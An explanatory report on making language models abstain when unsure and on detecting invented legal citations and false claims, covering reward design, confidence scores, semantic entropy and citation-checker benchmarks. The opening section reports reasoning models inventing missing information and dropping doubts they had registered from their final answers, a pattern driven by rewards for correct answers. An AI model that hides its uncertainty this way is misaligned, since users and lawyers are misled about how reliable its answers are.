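Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they were made from. Reasoning training improved accuracy but, surprisingly, reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The models sometimes invented the missing information. Their reasoning often included doubts that were left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a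 problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

Rewarding correct answers probably makes models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training and found that it got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Wei and colleagues' models also stopped abstaining when the reward treated an abstention like an error.

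Later evidence is mixed. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more but tended to make DeepSeek's models abstain less. AbstentionBench itself found no clear pattern when OpenAI's o1 reasoned for longer. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention, but a developer who rewards only correct answers is likely to get a model that reasons its way to a guess.

### Asking how confident the model is

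A milder instruction is to tell the model to answer and state its confidence, so that the user can ignore answers with confidence below some cut-off. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities.

The confidence a model states is often too high to be useful without adjustment. In a pilot test with 1,000 legal questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. When every listed holding was wrong, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Alrajeh had found the same problem with citations to data protection law.

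The confidence scores were still somewhat useful. When Demir discarded every answer with a confidence below 90, the number of wrong picks fell considerably. But finding a suitable cut-off requires a set of questions with known answers, which a law firm could assemble more easily than most individuals. Someone who assumes that "80% sure" means right four times in five will trust the model too much.

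### Adjusting the familiarity signal

Researchers can also change a model's internal states directly, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. A developer could use the same technique to strengthen the "unfamiliar" signal slightly in every conversation, so that the model declines to answer in borderline cases.

This would probably lead to fewer correct answers. When Zhong and colleagues suppressed a related signal, their models named the wrong authors for more academic papers. The signal seems to help a model recall facts as well as decide whether to answer, so turning it down could impair both.

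Reading the signal without changing it would avoid that damage. Software could measure how familiar a name is to the model and, when familiarity is low, withhold the answer or start a web search. Wu and colleagues tested a comparable idea using the critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict whether an answer will earn a reward. The critic's prediction was a strong estimate of confidence, and the model didn't have to write anything extra.

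Familiarity is also the wrong thing to measure in some of the most harmful situations. If a man shares his name with a notorious criminal, the name would seem familiar to the model, as Andrej Karpathy's did to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A request for court cases on a topic, like the one in *Mata v. Avianca*, may not include a name to check for familiarity.

Only developers and people who run open models themselves can make or read these adjustments. The experiments on names show that the signal affects refusals, but before using a given setting in a product, a developer would still have to measure how many correct answers it causes the model to withhold.

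### When the right precedent is missing

Demir's "Commit or Abstain?" tests abstention on a task that resembles checking a legal citation. It uses CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, but the statement of that case's holding is missing, and the model has to pick the right one from five candidates.

Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. In one example, a court had cited *In re Bernal* while refusing to create a new remedy for an appellant. All six generative models chose a holding from a different case.

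He compared these six with four decision models, a type of model TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with Jev. Decision models are built on language models, but they take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains Jev by rewarding probabilities that match how often the options turn out to be right. A user can then accept a holding only if, say, the probability of "none of these" is below 20%.

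These are the results for eight of the ten models. The last column, calculated from Demir's figures, combines the wrong holdings the models chose when the right one was on the list with those they chose when it was missing.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct | Wrong holding, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
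| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 49% |

Jev was the most cautious model, withholding an answer on a quarter of the questions that had a correct one. It still gave a wrong holding about as often overall as Gemini, because it made more mistakes when the right holding was on the list. The advantage of decision models is that they are adjustable and cheap. On the original questions, which always include the correct holding, pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini at about 1/55 of the cost.

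The low price makes it practical to double-check every answer. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option and sent everything else to a person. On the 3,720 questions in this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. The share of questions that went to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By Demir's count, the share of correct answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%.

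The method lowers the rate of wrong citations by 9.0 percentage points and raises the rate of unnecessary checks by 9.7 points, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Almost any lawyer would say it is far worse than that. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

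Agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since they still agreed on a wrong holding for nearly one question in ten. Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a Colombian law question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but a user can't tell in advance whether it will.

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, which can run on a firm's own computer, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Before this training, Qwen3-8B chose a wrong holding in 21.8% of the questions without a correct one, a lower rate than that of any model in the table. But it also abstained on 58.1% of the questions that did have a correct holding. After training, it chose a wrong holding in 31.2% of the first group and abstained on 24.6% of the second, both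 close to Jev's rates. A low rate of wrong answers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of needless abstentions.

The test is simpler than real legal research. Someone who asks a chatbot to find a case doesn't give it a list of options ending in "none of these". Demir also chose to remove the right holding from 31% of the questions, and nobody knows how often it is missing in practice. If it is rarely missing, a very cautious model will mostly cause unnecessary checks. The generative models were mainly the cheaper ones from each company, running with little or no reasoning, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

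### How much abstention will people accept?

The methods differ enormously in what they cost. These figures, calculated from the published results, show how many correct answers each one withheld for every ten wrong answers it prevented:

| Method | Questions | Correct answers withheld per ten errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B | Facts, from memory | 0.3 |
| Training with a penalty of 1, Qwen3.5-4B | Maths | 2 |
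| Answering twice and comparing, GPT-5 | Facts, from memory | 2 |
| R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Facts, from memory | 6 |
| Training with a penalty of 10, Qwen3.5-4B | Maths | 30 |

Part of the difference comes from how accurate each model was to begin with. Llama was wrong more often than right, so it had few correct answers to lose, while the maths model was already right 89% of the time. Similarly, a model that abstains from questions about obscure people should lose few correct answers, because most of its answers would have been wrong, but it should lose many more if it abstains when the person is famous.

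Companies have a commercial reason to let models decline to answer less often than these figures might justify. Kalai and colleagues point out that methods for reducing hallucinations often lower accuracy, which discourages developers from adopting them. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the ranking doesn't set the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow it by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 99%, or by guessing even when that chance is 10%.

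Companies don't seem to have settled on one level of caution. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious than Claude Fable 5.2. A user who gets "I don't know" from one chatbot may switch to another that always answers, and may not find out that the answer was false.

Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong legal citation is than an unnecessary check. He argues that the lawyer or firm should choose the level of caution, not the company selling the tool, because an appeal brief and a first motion by a self-represented litigant involve different risks. The choice is hardest for self-represented litigants, because a false citation can make them lose their case, but if the tool abstains, they may have to turn to a commercial database they can't afford.

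## Can invented citations and false claims be caught after they are written?

Software can catch most invented citations, but it also raises many false alarms. In a June 2026 test, an AI agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors in excerpts from legal briefs, but about six in ten of its warnings were about correct text. Methods that only compare a model's answers with each other need no legal database, but they miss any mistake the model makes every time.

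### Asking the same question again

A model that doesn't know a person's birthplace will often name a different town each time someone asks. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to measure how uncertain a model is. Software puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She comes from Leeds" count as one answer.

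In the simplest version, *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten times for the birthplace of a little-known judge:

| Answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds every time | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Leeds six times, Bradford three times, York once | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| Ten different towns | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

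*HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the highest possible value, here 2.30, to get a score between 0 and 1. The second row then scores 0.39. A developer can choose a cut-off and have the software withhold any answer that scores above it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, a statistic called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that treats every difference in wording as a different answer.

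They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. Comparing whole biographies wouldn't work, because one version might describe a person's family and another their career. The software therefore split the text into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was probably true.

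The grouping step can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the software treated these as conflicting answers. The extra answers also cost money. With one question per claim and three new answers per question, a biography with 60 claims would need 180 extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to estimate semantic entropy.

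### Mistakes that a model repeats

If the judge in the example comes from Bradford, ten answers of "Leeds" are all wrong but still have a semantic entropy of 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

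Those low scores follow almost automatically from how a repeated error is defined. More surprisingly, larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer varying errors than small ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, asking again will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes. This method already works badly for court decisions, since most of the stated holdings that passed Dahl and colleagues' consistency test were false.

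A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answers, and trained a small program to spot errors from the internal states of both. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Models can share many more errors on other tasks, as Manrique and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions about Colombian law.

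In long answers, software that looks for signs of uncertainty may miss false claims that follow an earlier one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four small Qwen3 models and found that semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 28–34% lower on the later claims in a run of false claims than on the first. The later claims were also nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). A model that has put someone at the wrong university may therefore seem quite sure of the false details that follow. When a biography contains one error, the next few sentences are also worth checking, even if the software raises no warning.

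### Checking citations against court records

A checker with access to court decisions can catch repeated errors too. To test such checkers, Liu and colleagues created LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put errors into half of them. The other 300 are stated holdings from Dahl and colleagues' data, most of them false.

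The researchers inserted each of the five kinds of citation error differently:

- Non-existent citation: software combined the name of a law reporter that doesn't exist with random volume and page numbers.
- Mismatched citation: software replaced the case name or the reporter citation with one from another real case.
- Incorrect page reference: software changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision.
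- Misquotation: a language model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
- Misrepresentation: a language model rewrote the holding so that its meaning changed.

Invented citations are probably easier to catch when they name a reporter that doesn't exist. A lawyer may notice at once that there is no "Cal. Rptr. 4th", but the citation for the invented *Holliday* decision in *Mata v. Avianca* gave a real volume and page.

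The GPT-5 agent could look up citations on CourtListener, search and read opinions, and search the web. It kept a running record of what it had confirmed. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt and took 15.3 on average.

Three measures describe the results:

- recall = errors correctly flagged / all errors
- precision = errors correctly flagged / all flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

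F1 is high only when both recall and precision are high. These are the results on the 390 excerpts that the researchers reserved for testing:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without the agent's tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

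The tools helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but 59% of its flags were still false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, had a false alarm rate of 24% among its flags, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 would suit a lawyer who is checking a draft and can investigate false alarms before filing it. Claude Code would be safer for someone about to accuse an opponent, though they should still confirm every flag.

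Recall varied greatly with the kind of error:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | Qwen3.6-27B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched citation | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Incorrect page reference | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Claude Code found 93.5% of the non-existent citations and 66.4% of the misrepresentations. Liu and colleagues list misquotations among the hardest errors for all the models, but GPT-5 found nearly all of them.

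GPT-5 had used all 30 of its allowed steps in 37% of the cases where it missed an error. It often wasted steps by repeating a lookup that had failed. The step limit would matter more in a complete brief. GPT-5 took roughly 4.4 steps per citation on the excerpts, which have about 3.5 citations each. At that rate, it would need about 4,400 steps to check the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations.

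### When most citations are correct

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false. The share is usually smaller in a chatbot's draft, and as errors become rarer, both citation checkers and model judges lose precision, meaning that a larger share of what they flag is correct.

The next table estimates the effect for 1,000 citations. It uses the error rates Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's drafts, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version. It assumes that each flag concerns one citation and that the checkers do as well as they did in the test. Under these assumptions, the published results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flags about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%.

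| False citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (as in the test) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| 66 | 55 | 373 | 13% | 41 | 60 | 41% |
| 12 | 10 | 395 | 3% | 8 | 64 | 11% |

These figures are rough. One citation can receive several flags, which would make the share of wrongly flagged citations lower than 40%. The two error rates also leave out misquotations and misrepresentations, so a real draft would contain more errors than these rates cover.

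Even a checker with low precision can save time. In the middle row, a lawyer who checked only the citations GPT-5 flagged would look at 428 instead of 1,000, but miss 11 of the 66 false ones. With Claude Code, the lawyer would check 101 and miss 25.

### Comparing a claim with the full opinion

Demir and Canbaz separately tested whether models could check a claim once they had the right decision. They gave the models the full text of a decision and one claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

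The test, called PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and don't address the rest. An AI model wrote the claims in the style of explanatory parentheticals in real briefs.

Gemini 3 Flash judged 97% of the claims correctly, the best of the seven models, and Llama 3.3 70B was last with 81%. Gemini 3 Flash had extracted the real examples used as patterns for the test, which may have given it an advantage.

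The models accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama. False claims that the court had discussed a precedent it never mentioned were the hardest to catch. Models also confused majority opinions with dissents.

Some models relied on prior knowledge of the law. One decision said only that a driver had violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law. Most models accepted a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, which is what that section covers. A lawyer might accept the claim too, but relying on prior knowledge could also lead a model to approve a correct statement of law that cites the wrong case.

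On average, the models recognised 97.8% of the supported claims, so they raised few false alarms. This suggests that many of the false alarms in LePhantomCite came from missing or incomplete court records, although the two tests used different models and tasks. Only eight claims fooled all seven models, while 290 fooled at least three, so a second model could catch some of the errors the first one misses.

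### Checkers on the market

Companies, universities and individuals now offer citation checkers. This table draws on a survey by Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, and on the sources discussed below it:

| Checker | Maker | What it looks for | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| PelAIkan | Damien Charlotin | Invented and misrepresented sources | Three documents a month free, then paid plans |
| RealityCheck | BriefCatch | Invented cases, misquotations, wrong holdings | Included in a subscription |
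| Cite Check Report | Clearbrief | Errors in citations to cases and evidence | Included in a subscription |
| Beyond Assure | Benchly | Invented citations, formatting errors, cases that don't fit the text | Included in a subscription |
| CiteSentinel | BrentWorks | Invalid case citations | From $19.99 per document |
| CiteCheck AI | LawDroid | Cases missing from public databases | Five documents free |
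| LOIS | Filevine | Invented cases, misquotations, misrepresentations | Part of a paid platform |
| Mellea-LRC | Georgia Tech | Invented citations and cases that don't support the text | Free, open source |

PelAIkan comes from Charlotin, the researcher who runs the database of AI hallucination cases and links some of the tool's reports to entries there, such as *Mendez v. City of Topeka*. The reports show what PelAIkan can catch, but not how often it misses an error or flags a correct citation. The price information comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a June post on the site TinyApps.

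BriefCatch's product marks each citation green, yellow or red and explains the result, according to Above the Law's *New tool catches AI hallucinations in legal briefs* (2026). BriefCatch demonstrated it on the brief from *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit had already found the errors.

Filevine, which sells software to law firms, tested its LOIS tool on 68 briefs in which courts had found problems. The company had not published the test when Legal Tech Monitor described it in *Filevine takes on Shepards and KeyCite with its own AI case law* (2026). LOIS verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged 38.2%, including 8.4% with severe problems such as a non-existent case or a misstated holding. In one brief, it found that a quotation about fault "of the sanctioned party" should have read "of the deponent".

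Filevine reports that LOIS caught the defects the courts had identified, but the article doesn't say what share of the roughly 790 flags were correct, and the company tested no briefs with a clean record. LOIS flagged something in every document, so readers can't use a flag alone to distinguish a careless brief from a careful one.

Georgia Tech students developed Mellea-LRC with funding from IBM. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that they tried it on 26 court filings with false citations and that it takes about eight minutes per document, but gives no error rate. The software framework behind it also works with small models that run on a laptop, which could help lawyers who can't send confidential drafts to an outside company. Black advises firms to investigate this confidentiality risk before buying a checker.

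### What free databases leave out

A checker can confirm only what it can look up. Liu and colleagues collected briefs that cited 27,949 different authorities, and CourtListener returned nothing for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these had Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which identify a decision only in those companies' databases.

Some models treat a missing record as proof that a citation is invented. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 avoided one false alarm by searching the web for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, and finding a federal court document that cited the same case and number.

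About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which largely explains the poor results on page references. Filevine also uses CourtListener's collection, but pays for additional citations and page numbers. Its collection doesn't yet include statutes or regulations.

CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions and marks those that overrule or criticise the earlier one. The best known are Shepard's from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Thomson Reuters.

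Even citators often disagree. Legal Tech Monitor cites a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite had marked the later decision as treating the earlier one negatively. All three did so in only 53 pairs. Hellyer calculated failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. These rates don't apply to citations in general, because the sample excluded pairs that no service had marked as negative. But a clean result from one citator doesn't guarantee that a decision is still good law.

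### How to check a citation by hand

A person can check a citation without any special software, apart from the last step. Take *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), which Liu and colleagues use to explain the parts of a citation:

1. Find the citation. Enter "997 F.2d 762" in CourtListener or another case database. If nothing comes up, search for the names of the parties and the docket number, then try a law library. Don't ask the chatbot whether the case is real, since ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was.
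2. Match the name. The result should be *Aves v. Shah*, from the Tenth Circuit in 1993. A small difference may be a typing error, but a different case means that the citation is wrong.
3. Read the passage. Go to page 767 and search for any quoted words. If the full quotation doesn't appear, search for two or three unusual words from it, because someone may have changed the rest.
4. Confirm the holding. Find out who won and why, then compare that with what the brief says. Make sure that the passage is the court's own view and not a dissent or a summary of one side's argument. In one brief that Filevine checked, a phrase that a court had supposedly ruled on appeared only in the plaintiff's request to return to work.
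5. Check whether it is still good law. Look up the decision in a citator and read any negative decisions that concern the same point. Without a subscription, search for later decisions that cite the case together with words such as "overruled" or "reversed". This is less reliable, so a law library with a citator is a better choice for an important case.

The first two steps take a few minutes and catch non-existent and mismatched citations. The third and fourth take longer, but new rules such as Florida's also require filers to verify that they have cited their authorities accurately.

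### How to check a claim about a person

No single database covers people's lives, but similar steps work:

1. Identify the person. Compare the age, home town, occupation or middle name with details from a reliable source. A matching name isn't enough, as the confusion between Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle showed.
2. Open the source. Check that the page exists, that it concerns the same person and that it makes the claim. The Wikipedia page that Google cited about James Keene said nothing about a life sentence.
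3. Find the original record. Look for a conviction in court records, a degree with the university, and a job with the employer.
4. Check the exact status and date. An accusation, a charge, a settlement and a conviction are different things, and a later court may have overturned a conviction.
5. Look for independent confirmation. Several websites may have copied the same false statement, or an AI system may have written them all.

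The third step can expose people who don't exist. A June 2026 post in Techdirt's *hallucinations* section names five people whom a website called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. None of them existed. A reader who found only the articles might have believed they were real, but could have learned otherwise by asking the EFF.

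These steps work less well for private people, who may have no public record of their education or work. Failing to find a record of someone's degree doesn't prove that the claim is false, and the person may be the only one who can confirm it. It is safest not to repeat an accusation of a crime that no court record or reliable report supports.
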